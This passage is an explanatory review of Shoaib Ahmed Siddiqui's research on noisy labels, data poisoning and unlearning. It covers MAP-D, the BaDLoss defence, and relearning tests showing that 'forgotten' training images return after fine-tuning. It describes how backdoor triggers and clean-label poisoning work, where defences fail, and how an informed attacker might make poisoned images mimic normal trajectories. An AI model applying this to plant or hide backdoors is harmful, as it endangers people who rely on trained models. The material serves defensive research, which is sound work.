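# Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui's research on robustness and the effects of training data

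## Who is Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui, and what has he studied?

Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui is a machine learning researcher who studies how neural networks learn from their training data and how they fail. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, which are adjusted by training on examples. Much of Siddiqui's work concerns the effects of individual examples, particularly whether researchers can recognise a wrong or malicious example from the way a network learns it, and whether they can remove its influence afterwards. Most of his experiments on these questions used image classifiers that are small by current standards.

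According to his homepage, which he wrote shortly before he started at Cambridge, Siddiqui took a bachelor's degree in computer science at NUST in Islamabad and a master's at TU Kaiserslautern in Germany. During the master's he also worked as a junior researcher at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI). He then interned with Thomas Breuel at NVIDIA Research in California, where they studied adversarial robustness, a network's ability to give the right answer when someone has altered its input to fool it. He did his doctoral work at the University of Cambridge under David Krueger. The latest dated item on his record is *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025), published at the machine learning conference NeurIPS. It is a paper on unlearning, which means removing the influence of chosen training examples from a finished model.

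### How a network learns from examples

An image classifier takes a picture and assigns a probability to each of a fixed set of classes. Each training example pairs a picture with a label, the name of the class it supposedly belongs to. The picture enters as a grid of numbers and goes through a series of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives using its weights, the adjustable numbers mentioned above, and passes the result to the next layer.

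The loss measures how wrong the network is on an example. For classifiers it is usually −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the example's label. The loss is about 0.1 when *p* is 0.9 and about 4.6 when *p* is 0.01. For each batch of examples, the training program works out which small change to every weight would reduce the loss, then makes those changes. An epoch is one full pass through the training set, and a training run may take hundreds of epochs. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually brief and on less data.

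The program already computes the losses, so a researcher can record them with almost no extra computation. An example's loss trajectory, or learning curve, is the list of its losses at each epoch. If a photograph of a cat is labeled "truck", the label conflicts with what the network learns from the other cats and trucks, so the loss tends to stay high for longer.

Two image datasets recur in this research. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Each image is 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes. The usual network is a ResNet (residual network), in which each small group of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. This makes very deep networks easier to train. The number in a name such as ResNet-18 or ResNet-50 is the layer count.

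### The publication record

The bibliography database CSAuthors lists at least 39 papers by Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui from 2017 to early 2025. These include one correction notice and two works that each appear in two versions, leaving 36 distinct works. A second bibliography, dblp, runs only to September 2024 but gives the full order of authors. It covers 33 of the 36 works, and Siddiqui is first author on 14 of those. In machine learning, the first author has usually led the work.

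Siddiqui's early research was on scanned documents. He led six papers on them, several about finding tables and working out their structure, and contributed to two more on documents and book covers. He also led three papers and contributed to five others on time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as sensor readings. Most of these were about spotting anomalies or explaining a network's decisions. He contributed to six applied papers in medicine and engineering, all led by colleagues, on subjects including seizure detection and solar panels.

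The other eleven papers are about neural networks more broadly, covering how they generalise, how to shrink them and where they break. Siddiqui led five of these. One of the five, *Metadata Archaeology* (Siddiqui, Rajkumar and colleagues, 2022), uses learning curves to infer the type of each training example. The six that others led include a 2024 paper by Neel Alex, with Siddiqui as second author, on a defence against data poisoning called BaDLoss. Data poisoning is the planting of altered examples in a training set. Krueger is a co-author of all four papers that Siddiqui led between 2022 and September 2024, and of the 2025 unlearning paper. CSAuthors gives no author order for the three remaining titles, two on language models and one on weather forecasting.

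### Early work on bad labels and fragile networks

Siddiqui was interested in bad training examples before his time at Cambridge. In *Interpreting Deep Models through the Lens of Data*, Mercier, Siddiqui and colleagues (2020) flipped the labels of 10%, 25% or 50% of the training examples in three time-series datasets and trained networks on the result. They then ranked the examples by how suspicious they were and counted how many flipped labels a person would catch by inspecting only the top of the ranking.

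Mercier and colleagues took two ranking methods from research on explaining networks. Influence functions estimate how a prediction would change if one training example counted for slightly more. Representer points express the network's output as a weighted sum of contributions from the training examples. The team compared both methods with ranking by training loss, highest first, and with a random order. The table gives the share of flipped labels that each method caught when 10% of labels were wrong and a person inspected 10% of the data.

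| Data | Training loss | Influence functions, best variant | Representer points, best variant | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic anomalies | 94.1% | 84.4% | 11.7% | 9.4% |
| Character trajectories | 87.7% | 81.2% | 38.4% | 8.7% |
| FordB | 70.9% | 45.7% | 9.4% | 11.4% |

The comparison gives influence functions an advantage, since someone with an unchecked dataset would not know which variant to pick. The loss still did better on all three datasets. Training already computes it, whereas influence functions required a lot of extra computation.

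Ranking by loss depends on the network having first learned roughly the right thing, though, and it failed when half the labels in the anomaly data were wrong. The network's accuracy was then only 17% on a task with two classes, far worse than guessing. Inspecting half the data in order of loss caught 17% of the flipped labels, while a random order caught 50%. The network had probably learned the wrong labels as the rule, so the correct ones looked like errors.

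Mercier and colleagues also found that catching more wrong labels did not guarantee a better classifier. Deleting the flagged examples without checking them worked no better than leaving them in. The methods also missed different examples. In one sample with 13 flipped labels, using the loss caught 11, while using representer points caught only two, including one that every other method missed. All of this work used a single loss per example, while the later work on learning curves also keeps the history of losses.

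At NVIDIA, Siddiqui and Breuel (2021) studied which parts of a network make it vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are pictures with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier answer wrongly. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which the network trains on pictures that an attack has already altered. In *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, they trained a whole network either normally or adversarially and split it into six modules. They then reset some modules to random weights and retrained only those on the other kind of data, keeping the rest frozen.

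On CIFAR-10, with two ResNets and two networks of an older design called VGG, adversarially retraining the early layers made the networks much more robust, while retraining only the late layers did not. In the reverse experiment, retraining just the first two modules of a robust network on ordinary pictures removed its robustness but barely changed its accuracy on ordinary pictures.

Their explanation is that an attack produces activations (the numbers that the network's layers produce) unlike those for normal pictures, rather than simply making a cat look like a truck to the network. In an undefended ResNet-50, the activations for normal and attacked pictures already differed after the first block and hardly overlapped after the fourth. Adversarial training brought them close together, so a detector that looks for unusual activations will tend to fail on adversarially trained networks, which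 remain open to some attacks.

Siddiqui and Breuel conclude that retraining the early layers is necessary and sufficient for robustness. The claim of sufficiency holds best for small images. On ImageNet, where they tested only a ResNet-50 with a form of adversarial training that takes less compute, the middle modules mattered too. They also used an attack weaker than the strongest available, which is reasonable for comparing layers but makes the absolute robustness figures less informative.

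Ordinary accuracy did not reveal the loss of robustness in that experiment, and the same can happen without an attacker. In the 2022 paper *Are Deep Models Robust against Real Distortions?*, Saifullah, Siddiqui and colleagues tested eight networks that sort scanned documents by type. They applied 21 kinds of distortion, such as blur, stains, low contrast and paper texture, at five levels of severity, which produced 4.2 million distorted test images for the larger of their two benchmarks.

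They scored each network by adding up its error rates over the five severities of a distortion, dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network, and averaging over all distortions. A score of 100 means the network is as fragile as AlexNet, and lower is better. On the larger benchmark, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 had nearly the same accuracy on clean documents, 91.0% and 90.4%, but scored 65 and 94. On fibrous noise, which imitates worn paper, ResNet-50 made about 1.8 times as many errors as AlexNet, although it was the more accurate of the two on clean documents. In some cases accuracy fell from about 90% to about 40%. The distortions were simulated in software, so the exact figures may not carry over to office scans of real damaged paper. But the gap between VGG-16 and ResNet-50 is large enough that the general lesson probably does. Clean accuracy, the share of ordinary test inputs that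 a model gets right, can hide big differences in how models behave on other inputs, and poisoning attacks exploit this too.

### His views on AI risk

Siddiqui has written little about why his research matters for the risks of advanced AI. His fullest account is *Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui*, a short, undated statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. He writes that as AI systems become more capable, people will need to understand them and ensure that they act in accordance with human values, which the field calls alignment. He allows that alignment could arise implicitly during learning, but thinks developers will most likely have to put it in through explicit mechanisms, which he does not specify. He believes failure could be catastrophic and could threaten humanity's existence.

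He names three research interests that bear on the problem. The first is the empirical theory of deep learning, by which he means trying to understand these systems before maximising their performance. The second is interpretability, or trying to build models that explain their predictions faithfully. The third is developing more biologically plausible systems, from which he hopes to learn how to build values into a model directly instead of having it learn them from data. He suggests that people seem to have a moral compass that does not depend on what they know about the world.

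He also writes on his homepage that most simple alignment problems come from drastic differences between the way human brains and artificial systems process information. His profile at Cambridge's Computational and Biological Learning Lab, from his first year as a doctoral student, describes his alignment work as "the myopic problem of robustness", presumably because robustness concerns failures that present systems already have. He appears to have published nothing else on his views about AI risk.

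The biological argument is weak as it stands. Human brains all process information in much the same way, yet people still disagree about values. A brain-like learning rule would also determine how a network changes its weights, which is separate from what it ends up valuing.

### Learning without full backpropagation

Siddiqui pursued his interest in biology in one substantial piece of research, *Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning at Scale* (2023), written with Krueger, Yann LeCun of Meta and New York University, and Stéphane Deny of Aalto University. They looked for an alternative to full backpropagation, the procedure used to work out weight changes in nearly all current networks. Backpropagation starts from the loss at the last layer and calculates backwards, layer by layer, how much each weight contributed to it. Many neuroscientists doubt that the brain does anything like this.

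They cut a ResNet-50 into four blocks, gave each block its own loss and stopped the backward calculation at the borders. Pictures still pass forward through all four blocks, but each block learns only from its own errors. The loss, Barlow Twins, needs no labels. The training program makes two differently distorted copies of each picture and computes a list of features for each copy. It then measures, over a batch of pictures, the correlation *C*ᵢⱼ between feature *i* of one copy and feature *j* of the other. The loss is

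Σᵢ (1 − *C*ᵢᵢ)² + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ≠ᵢ *C*ᵢⱼ²

The first sum is small when each feature is the same for both copies, and the second is small when different features carry different information. The constant λ sets their relative weight.

They tested the network on ImageNet by freezing it and training a linear classifier on its output. The blockwise network reached 70.48% accuracy, compared with 71.57% for full backpropagation. Ordinary label-based training of each block worked less well because the early blocks discarded information that later blocks could have used. Training the blocks one after another instead of simultaneously also lowered accuracy, from 68.84% to 67.12% in a simpler version of the method.

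Siddiqui and colleagues acknowledge that backpropagation still runs inside each block, and they saw no practical advantage in the method at that point. Their experiments suggested that the gap would widen with more and smaller blocks. The blockwise network was also less robust to degraded images than the normal one. They cite neuroscience and savings in memory and energy as reasons for the work, so only Siddiqui's short statement links it to human values.

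Others have since followed up on two of these points. *Blockwise* had suggested that the method might suit networks that learn by filling in hidden parts of an image, and *Depth-Wise Representation Development Under Blockwise Self-Supervised Learning for Video Vision Transformers* (2026) applies blockwise training to such a model for video. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* (2026) trains each layer separately, again with the Barlow Twins loss. On CIFAR-10, one small network at 32 times its original width was more accurate with layer-by-layer training than with full backpropagation, which suggests that extra width can make up for at least some of the accuracy lost by dividing the network more finely.

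## Can learning curves reveal mislabelled, corrupted or poisoned training data?

Ranking examples by a single loss, as Mercier and colleagues did in 2020, groups together examples that are hard for different reasons. A high loss may come from a wrong label, but it may also come from a correct label on an unusual picture, such as a school bus photographed from above. Deleting both would remove the bus picture, which the network could still have learned from. The whole loss trajectory holds more information because, even if the network has memorised both examples by the end of a long run, their losses will often have fallen differently during training.

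Other researchers had used this history before Siddiqui. Pleiss and colleagues condensed it into one score per example, which separates difficult examples from mislabelled ones. In 2020, Swayamdipta and colleagues, working with text, used the mean and variance of the network's confidence in the given label to sort examples into easy, hard and confusing. The survey *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes a method by Jia and colleagues that is closer to Siddiqui's. They deliberately mislabelled some examples, recorded how a network learned them, and classified the resulting curves to detect other wrong labels.

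In *Metadata Archaeology*, Siddiqui and colleagues extended the idea to any type of example for which a researcher can supply samples. Their method is called Metadata Archaeology via Probe Dynamics (MAP-D). They presented the paper as a talk at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2023, where the organisers listed it as a "top 25%" paper.

### How MAP-D works

The specimens are probes, training examples whose type the researcher knows in advance. Siddiqui and colleagues built 250 for each category, without human labelling:

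- Typical and atypical probes are the examples with the highest and lowest "consistency scores", which measure how well networks classify an example that was missing from their training data.
- Corrupted probes are pictures with random noise added, mostly still recognisable to a person.
- Random-label probes are ordinary pictures with labels drawn at random.
- Random-input probes are pure noise, also with random labels.

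In a harder test, they added pictures from outside the dataset's usual range. The scores for typical and atypical examples came from earlier work by Jiang and colleagues. To use those two categories on a new dataset, somebody would first have to compute the scores by training networks on many subsets of the data.

The probes go into the training set with everything else. The network trains as usual while the program records the losses. After *t* epochs an ordinary example has a trajectory *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₜ) and each probe has a trajectory *g* = (*g*₁, …, *g*ₜ). The program measures the Euclidean distance between them:

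*d*(*s*, *g*) = √[(*s*₁ − *g*₁)² + … + (*s*ₜ − *g*ₜ)²]

It then finds the *k* probes nearest to the example and counts how many belong to each category *m*:

*p*(*m* | *s*) = (number of the *k* nearest probes in category *m*) / *k*

Siddiqui and colleagues used *k* = 20 throughout. If 17 of an example's 20 nearest probes have random labels and the other three are atypical, MAP-D gives the example an 85% probability of being mislabelled and a 15% probability of being atypical.

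Suppose an image has losses of (2.3, 2.1, 2.0) over three epochs. A clean probe, which the network learned quickly, had losses of (1.5, 0.6, 0.2), and a mislabelled probe had losses of (2.4, 2.2, 1.9). The image's distance from the clean probe is √(0.8² + 1.5² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.48, and its distance from the mislabelled probe is √(0.1² + 0.1² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.17. The image's losses resemble the mislabelled probe's, so someone should inspect it.

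The percentages can mislead because every category has the same number of probes, while real datasets contain far more good examples than bad ones. In a hypothetical dataset of 10,000 images with 1% of labels wrong, a method that catches 80% of the mislabelled images and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would flag 80 bad images and 495 good ones. Those flags would still be a big help to a person who could never check all 10,000 images, but they would be a poor basis for deleting images automatically.

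### What MAP-D achieved

To test MAP-D, Siddiqui and colleagues made another 250 examples per category and checked whether it could identify their categories. Using a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and the four categories that were easiest to separate, MAP-D was right about 82% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Accuracy fell to about 78% when they added random-label examples and pictures from outside the dataset. MAP-D often confused these two categories because their learning curves overlap. The researchers made the test examples the same way as the probes, so the results provide little evidence of how well MAP-D identifies errors that arise in other ways, such as an annotator regularly mixing up two dog breeds.

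The real ImageNet training images that matched random-label probes included wrongly labelled digital watches, images in which the labelled object was barely visible, and images of several objects for which more than one label could be correct. The category therefore contains images whose labels are hard for the network to predict, and only some of those labels are wrong.

The team also used MAP-D to correct labels during training. They replaced each label with a mixture of the original label, weighted by the probability that the example was clean, and the network's own prediction, weighted by the probability that it was mislabelled. At most noise levels this did about as well as methods designed only for wrong labels. Under extreme noise it did better than a method by Arazo and colleagues, which fits two overlapping distributions to the losses, one for clean examples and one for noisy ones.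 Accuracy was about 59% against 47% on CIFAR-10, and 16.5% against 6.5% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, though 16.5% is still too low to be much use. Perhaps more usefully, MAP-D worked nearly as well when correction began after 10 epochs as after 105, while Arazo's method got much worse in some conditions.

Another experiment used MAP-D to decide which images were worth training on. The data was Clothing1M, a set of clothing pictures from the web with many wrong labels. From each batch of 320 images, the program trained on the 32 with the highest score:

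score = [*p*(clean) + (1 − the network's confidence in the label)] / 2

A high score means the image looks clean and the network has not yet learned it. Choosing by loss alone would favour mislabelled images. The team reports a roughly tenfold speed-up over choosing images uniformly at random. The program still has to compute the loss of all 320 images before it can choose, so total computation probably falls by less. MAP-D also reached higher accuracy than RHO Loss, an earlier selection method that needs a second network. But the team forced its selection to include every clothing class, which helped a lot, and it acknowledges that the same step would probably have helped RHO Loss.

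They also looked for minority groups, such as water birds photographed on land in a dataset where most water birds appear on water. A network can do well on average by learning the background and still fail on these pictures. MAP-D found them at least as well as Just Train Twice, which treats any example the network has not learned after a certain number of epochs as part of a minority group. They used the complete validation set as probes for this test, instead of 250 examples per category, so the method needed a fair number of examples whose group was already known.

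This approach assumes that different types of example have separable trajectories. Siddiqui and colleagues call this a strong assumption, and it partly fails for their two hardest categories, which the method confuses. They also tested only images and two ResNet networks. For text, *Curating Datasets for Better Performance with Example Training Dynamics* (2023) builds on the measures of Swayamdipta and colleagues instead. It reports that scores computed with one model can help in training others, so a single audit could be used for several models.

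### BaDLoss: looking for planted examples

Wrong labels usually get into a dataset by accident, but data poisoning is deliberate, and to catch it a MAP-D user would need probes for an attack they have never seen. *Protecting Against Simultaneous Data Poisoning Attacks* (Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only clean probes. Its defence, BaDLoss, treats an example as suspicious if its trajectory is far from those of examples known to be good. Neel Alex and Siddiqui contributed equally to the paper, which appeared as a poster at ICLR 2025. Siddiqui ran the first experiments showing that the idea could work, and Alex ran all the experiments in the final version.

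These attacks install a backdoor. The attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to a small share of the training images and usually changes their labels to a chosen class. The trained network classifies ordinary images normally but assigns images that contain the trigger to the chosen class. In a "clean-label" attack, the attacker changes only the images and the labels stay correct, so checking the labels doesn't reveal the attack.

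Earlier defences relied on conflicting assumptions about whether poisoned images are easier or harder to learn than clean ones. Anti-Backdoor Learning, by Li and colleagues, looks for examples with an unusually low loss early in training, while other defences assume that poisoned examples are harder to learn. Both can happen. A trigger looks much the same in every poisoned image, so a network may learn it sooner than the varied shapes and colours of a cat. But if the trigger is faint or rare, the network misses it at first, and the loss stays high as it would for any mislabelled image. Alex and colleagues found that one blended-noise attack on CIFAR-10 was harder to learn than clean images when few images carried it and easier when many did. Examples from another attack, which used an optimised trigger, had a higher loss than clean ones until epoch 10 and a lower loss after that.

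BaDLoss therefore measures distance in either direction. The defender starts with 250 images known to be clean, trains a network on the whole dataset for 30% of the normal number of epochs and records all the losses. The score of an example with trajectory *s* is

score(*s*) = Σ ln(‖*s* − *g*‖ + ε)

where the sum runs over the 50 nearest clean probes *g*, the double bars stand for Euclidean distance, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents a logarithm of zero. In the invented example above, an image with losses of (0.4, 0.1, 0.1) would lie 1.21 from the clean probe. It could get a high score although the network learned it faster than the probe. The defender then discards the 40% of examples with the highest scores and trains a new network from scratch on the rest.

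For ImageNet, 15 epochs of losses take up only 72 megabytes. Most of the extra cost is the preliminary training run.

### Several attacks at once

Researchers nearly always test defences against one attack at a time. Alex and colleagues point out that a dataset collected from the web could contain several attacks, from one or more attackers. They put seven kinds of attack into CIFAR-10 together, including small patches, blended patterns and changes to an image's frequencies. They put six into GTSRB, a set of German traffic-sign photographs in 43 classes of very unequal size. Without a defence, the networks learned nearly all of the attacks, and accuracy on clean images fell by less than one percentage point. Some attacks made others more effective. A single-pixel trigger on GTSRB succeeded 1% of the time alone and 93% of the time alongside the other attacks, possibly because a patch attack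 had trained the network to focus on the same corner of the image.

The table gives average attack success, with clean accuracy in brackets. The competing method shown for each dataset had the lowest attack success among those that kept clean accuracy above 80%. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

| Data | No defence | BaDLoss | Best usable rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 81.12% (91.76%) | 7.98% (88.43%) | Spectral Signatures, 46.36% (90.82%) |
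| GTSRB | 89.24% (97.09%) | 10.29% (94.75%) | Frequency Analysis, 73.91% (97.43%) |
| Imagenette | 72.81% (90.85%) | 19.17% (85.58%) | Cognitive Distillation, 24.68% (88.13%) |
| ImageNet | 88.57% (57.99%) | 15.61% (54.49%) | none tested |

These reductions are large on average, but some attacks still worked about half the time, which would still be useful to an attacker. On GTSRB, the frequency attack succeeded 49% of the time after BaDLoss. The success rate of a clean-label attack with a striped pattern fell only from 57% to 53% on Imagenette and from 68% to 46% on ImageNet.

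### How fair is the comparison?

In their preprint's abstract, Alex, Siddiqui and colleagues (2024) report an average attack success under "other defenses" of 64.48% on CIFAR-10 and 84.28% on GTSRB. Those averages are correct only if the undefended network is counted as a defence. The six actual defences average about 61.7% and 83.5%. The error is small, and the conference version, which includes eight rival defences, gives correct averages of 63.44% and 74.83%. A defender would choose the best rival rather than an average one, and on Imagenette BaDLoss beats the best rival by less than six points, with lower clean accuracy.

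The amount of data discarded matters more. BaDLoss removes 40% of the training set, while Spectral Signatures, Anti-Backdoor Learning and Cognitive Distillation each removed 15% in these experiments. About 4,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images (8%) were poisoned, so at least 16,000 of the 20,000 images BaDLoss discards were clean.

Alex and colleagues also ran BaDLoss with smaller cuts, which allows a rough but fairer comparison. On CIFAR-10, discarding 20% of the training images left an average attack success of 60.24%, worse than with Spectral Signatures, which discarded 15%. On GTSRB, discarding 10% left 48.16%, while the three rival methods that discarded 15% left between 81% and 86%. So BaDLoss seems to be better at finding poisoned images on GTSRB, but on CIFAR-10 much of its lead may come from discarding more images. The team did not run the rival methods with a 40% cut, which would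 have settled this.

They also chose the 40% figure after seeing how often the attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10, which a real defender could not do without knowing the triggers. They then used it on GTSRB without further tuning, so the GTSRB result is better evidence. The CIFAR-10 number also varies a little. In their comparison of different cuts, the 40% setting leaves 11.35% instead of 7.98%, mostly because of one blended-noise attack. They don't explain the difference, but it is too small to change the overall conclusion.

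BaDLoss is not always the best defence against a single attack. It did very well on CIFAR-10, where average attack success was 4.02%, though clean accuracy dropped from 91.89% to 85.05%. On GTSRB, average attack success was 32.70% with BaDLoss and 9.72% with Neural Cleanse, an older defence that also kept higher clean accuracy. Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest change that would push every image into a given class, and flags a class if it needs a much smaller change than the others. When attackers have targeted many classes, no class stands out. In the tests with simultaneous attacks, Neural Cleanse had no effect on CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. Defenders don't know in advance how many attacks there are, which is a reasonable argument for BaDLoss even where a more specialised defence would have done better.

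### Rare classes and informed attackers

BaDLoss discards many clean images, especially from rare classes. On GTSRB it removed 25.5% of the clean images in the most common classes and 52.5% in the rarest, which had only 140 images each on average. The network has few examples of these rare signs to learn from, so its losses on them fluctuate more and look abnormal. Removing them has little effect on overall accuracy because rare signs make up little of the test set, but a car still needs to recognise them. Alex and colleagues suggest including a minimum number of clean probes from every class, but they did not test this.

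Small datasets also make detection harder. Imagenette, with only about 9,500 training images, was the only dataset where BaDLoss failed to stop the simple patch attack. Using several attacks at once also causes sudden spikes in the loss. BaDLoss skips the affected epochs, but the remaining noise still makes detection worse.

An attacker who knows about BaDLoss could try to make poisoned images follow normal trajectories. Alex and colleagues acknowledge this but ran no experiment on it, arguing that such an attack would need too many training runs to be practical. That seems too confident, because the network learned the images in their own blended-noise attack more slowly than clean images when they were a small share of the data, and faster when they were a larger share. At some share in between, the images may look fairly normal without any elaborate optimisation. The attacker would still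 have to guess how the defender trains the network, which makes the attack harder, but without an experiment we can't know how much protection BaDLoss would still give.

The preprint also lists a limitation that the conference version leaves out. BaDLoss relies on supervised training, where each example has a label. Alex and colleagues cite work by Changjiang Li and others on contrastive learning, a form of self-supervised training in which the network learns by comparing pictures without labels. The trajectories of clean and poisoned examples are much more alike in contrastive learning, so Alex and colleagues expected BaDLoss to work far worse there.

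### What later research adds

Later studies found more evidence that learning curves contain information about poisoning, but they disagree about which part of training to examine. In *LoSplit*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied neural networks that process graphs (sets of linked items). They found that the loss on attacked items settles early in training, and used this to build a defence. *Exploring Dynamic Properties of Backdoor Training Through Information Bottleneck* (2025) reports that attacks differ in how they affect the course of training, which is consistent with the mixed results of the BaDLoss experiments.

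Gao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?*, found that the raw loss trajectories of clean and poisoned examples overlap so much that separating them directly is almost impossible. Their method, Telltale, takes only the part of each trajectory after the network has mostly finished learning and converts it into a spectrum, which shows how strongly the loss fluctuates at different speeds. It then groups similar spectra and treats the outliers as poisoned, so it needs no clean probes. In their tests on images, audio and text, it identified at least 95.52% of poisoned examples and wrongly flagged at most 0.61% of clean ones.

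The overlap that Gao and colleagues describe would explain why BaDLoss has to discard so much, since removing nearly all of the poisoned images would also mean removing many clean ones. Telltale's false-alarm rate is far lower, but Gao and colleagues highlight comparisons with two other defences, ASSET and CT, and their attacks and data differ from those in the BaDLoss paper. The two sets of figures therefore can't be used to judge which method would do better on the same poisoned dataset.

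*SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 backdoor defences and found that over 73% had been evaluated on CIFAR-10 or on MNIST, a simple set of handwritten digits. Almost none had been tested against attackers who knew the defence. When the team re-ran a selection of defences on harder data and against stealthier attacks, many of the published results did not hold up. BaDLoss was tested on ImageNet, a harder dataset than most defences have faced, but it also lacks tests against attackers who know the defence. No independent group appears to have published a test of either MAP-D or BaDLoss.

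## Does unlearning remove the influence of training examples?

A defender who uses BaDLoss removes the suspicious examples and trains a new network from scratch. Retraining a large model is too expensive to do each time a bad example is found or a person asks a company to delete their data. Unlearning methods instead briefly adjust the finished model. The adjusted model may behave as if it had never trained on the unwanted examples, but some of their influence may remain in its weights.

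In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui and colleagues looked for this hidden influence by training unlearned models a little further. Other researchers had already found that such training can bring back supposedly unlearned knowledge in language models, a problem called relearning. But complete unlearning is hard to define for language models, because a model that has unlearned how to make bioweapons should still know biology, and it may work out some forbidden facts from permitted ones.

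Unlearning is supposed to produce a model like one trained without the unwanted images. With small image classifiers, the team could train that second model for comparison, because training a ResNet-18 took about three hours on one graphics card.

### How they tested unlearning

The forget set *F* contains the examples to unlearn, and the retain set *R* contains the rest of the training set *D*. The experiment compares two models:

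unlearned model = unlearn(train(*D*), *R*, *F*)

retrained model = train(*R*)

Both training runs started from the same random weights. The team then fine-tuned each model on *R* plus 0, 10 or 100 images from *F*, and measured its accuracy on forgotten images held out of the fine-tuning. Unlearning has worked if the unlearned model does no better on these images than the retrained model. The unlearned model should also stay accurate on ordinary test images.

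In CIFAR-10, the forget set was either 500 of the 5,000 airplane images or 500 images from all classes (1% of the data). In CIFAR-100, it was 50 of the 500 apple images. Most experiments used a ResNet-18, and some used a ResNet-34. The original training lasted 300 epochs, unlearning 100, and the final fine-tuning usually 10.

The table lists the existing methods they tested, according to what each one acts on.

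| Acts on | Method | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | SCRUB | Pushes predictions on the forget set away from the original model's and keeps the others close |
| Outputs | NegGrad+ | Raises the loss on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set |
| Outputs | Random Relabeling | Gives each forgotten image a new random label at every step |
| Internal representations | Circuit Breakers | Changes the activations for forgotten images in two layers and preserves them for other images |
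| Weights | Catastrophic Forgetting | Fine-tunes on the retain set while steadily shrinking the weights |
| Weights | L1-Sparse | Does the same with a penalty that drives many weights to zero |
| Weights | Selective Synaptic Dampening | Shrinks the weights that matter most to the forget set, then fine-tunes on the retain set |
| Weights | Weight Attenuation | Halves every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set |
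| Weights | Weight Dropout | Sets a random 20% of weights to zero, then fine-tunes on the retain set |

### The forgotten images come back

Methods such as SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabeling looked successful immediately after unlearning, when accuracy on the forgotten airplanes had dropped to around 50%, close to the retrained model's. Siddiqui and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on only the retain set, which contained none of the forgotten images. Accuracy on the forgotten airplanes rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained model's stayed just under 50%.

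The retrained model learned from the same 49,500 remaining images and still got more than half of the forgotten airplanes wrong. Fine-tuning on those images therefore can't explain the unlearned model's extra accuracy, which must come from something it kept from its original training.

The forgotten airplanes were all atypical examples, chosen with the same consistency scores used to choose the probes for MAP-D. A network can recognise a typical airplane from other airplanes, and the retrained model was already almost perfect on typical forgotten images, so a high score after fine-tuning could not show whether any influence remained. The same was true of randomly chosen images, most of which are typical. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much influence typical examples leave behind, but it does cover the examples that a network has to memorise, which are probably the ones that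 matter most for privacy.

The contrast was even clearer when the forget set came from all ten classes. The retrained model's accuracy stayed very low even after it trained on 100 of the forgotten images, because learning one unusual image does little to help a network classify another. Many of the unlearned models again reached nearly 100%.

The choice of fine-tuning images also mattered. When the team fine-tuned a SCRUB model on test images, which it had never seen, its knowledge of the forgotten images returned less strongly than after fine-tuning on the retain set. This suggests that retraining on familiar images helps restore what the model had learned alongside them, although the team tested this only with SCRUB.

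A common privacy test, the membership inference attack, would not have revealed the problem. The attacker tries to work out from a model's behaviour whether an example was in its training data. The team's simple version was right 51.6% of the time against SCRUB and 52.2% against the retrained model, compared with 50% for guessing, though a stronger attack might have done better. Reducing the numerical precision of the weights can bring back unlearned knowledge in language models, but it did not bring back the images here.

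The evidence is weaker on Imagenette, which has larger pictures. Fine-tuning on the retain set raised SCRUB's accuracy on forgotten images from 86% to 93%, while the retrained model's fell from 68% to 64%. Most of the final gap between them was therefore visible before fine-tuning. The team also ran each experiment only once, arguing that the differences were large. That is reasonable for a jump from 50% to nearly 100%, but less so for ranking methods that are a few points apart.

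### Distance and barriers between models

Siddiqui and colleagues suspected that the vulnerable methods had barely changed the model's weights. The first of their two measures was the L2 distance, ‖θ_P − θ_U‖₂, between the original weights θ_P and the unlearned weights θ_U. MAP-D uses the same distance to compare loss trajectories, but here it is taken over all the weights, about 11 million in a ResNet-18. SCRUB, Circuit Breakers and Random Relabeling moved the weights only a short distance. Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse, which resisted relearning better, moved them further. Fine-tuning on the retain set without any penalty on the weights failed to unlearn the images at all.

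Linear mode connectivity concerns the models that lie between the two. For each α from 0 to 1, the team built a network with the weights

θ(α) = (1 − α)θ_P + αθ_U

and measured its accuracy. At α = 0.5, every weight is the average of its values in the two models. If the networks along the line all work about as well as the two at the ends, the models are linearly connected. If the loss rises sharply somewhere in between, there is a barrier. Formally, a path has no barrier if

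L(θ(α)) ≤ (1 − α)L(θ_P) + αL(θ_U)

for every α, where L is the loss.

The team found a barrier between the original and retrained models, although both started from the same random weights. They also found barriers for Catastrophic Forgetting and L1-Sparse, but none for SCRUB. A small distance and the absence of a barrier were therefore both associated with poor resistance, and distance was the more reliable indicator.

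### Three methods that move the weights further

They then designed three methods to separate the unlearned model from the original.

Weight Distortion adds normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.02 to every weight, then fine-tunes on the retain set. In a network with 11 million weights, the noise alone moves the weights a distance of about 0.02 × √11,000,000 ≈ 66.

**Weight Dist Reg** rewards distance during training. With a constant λ that sets the strength of the reward, it minimises

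L(θ; *R*) − λ‖θ − θ_P‖₂

**Connectivity-Based Fine-Tuning (CBFT)** tries to build a barrier. It trains the model to do well on the retain set while making the network halfway to the original do badly on all the data:

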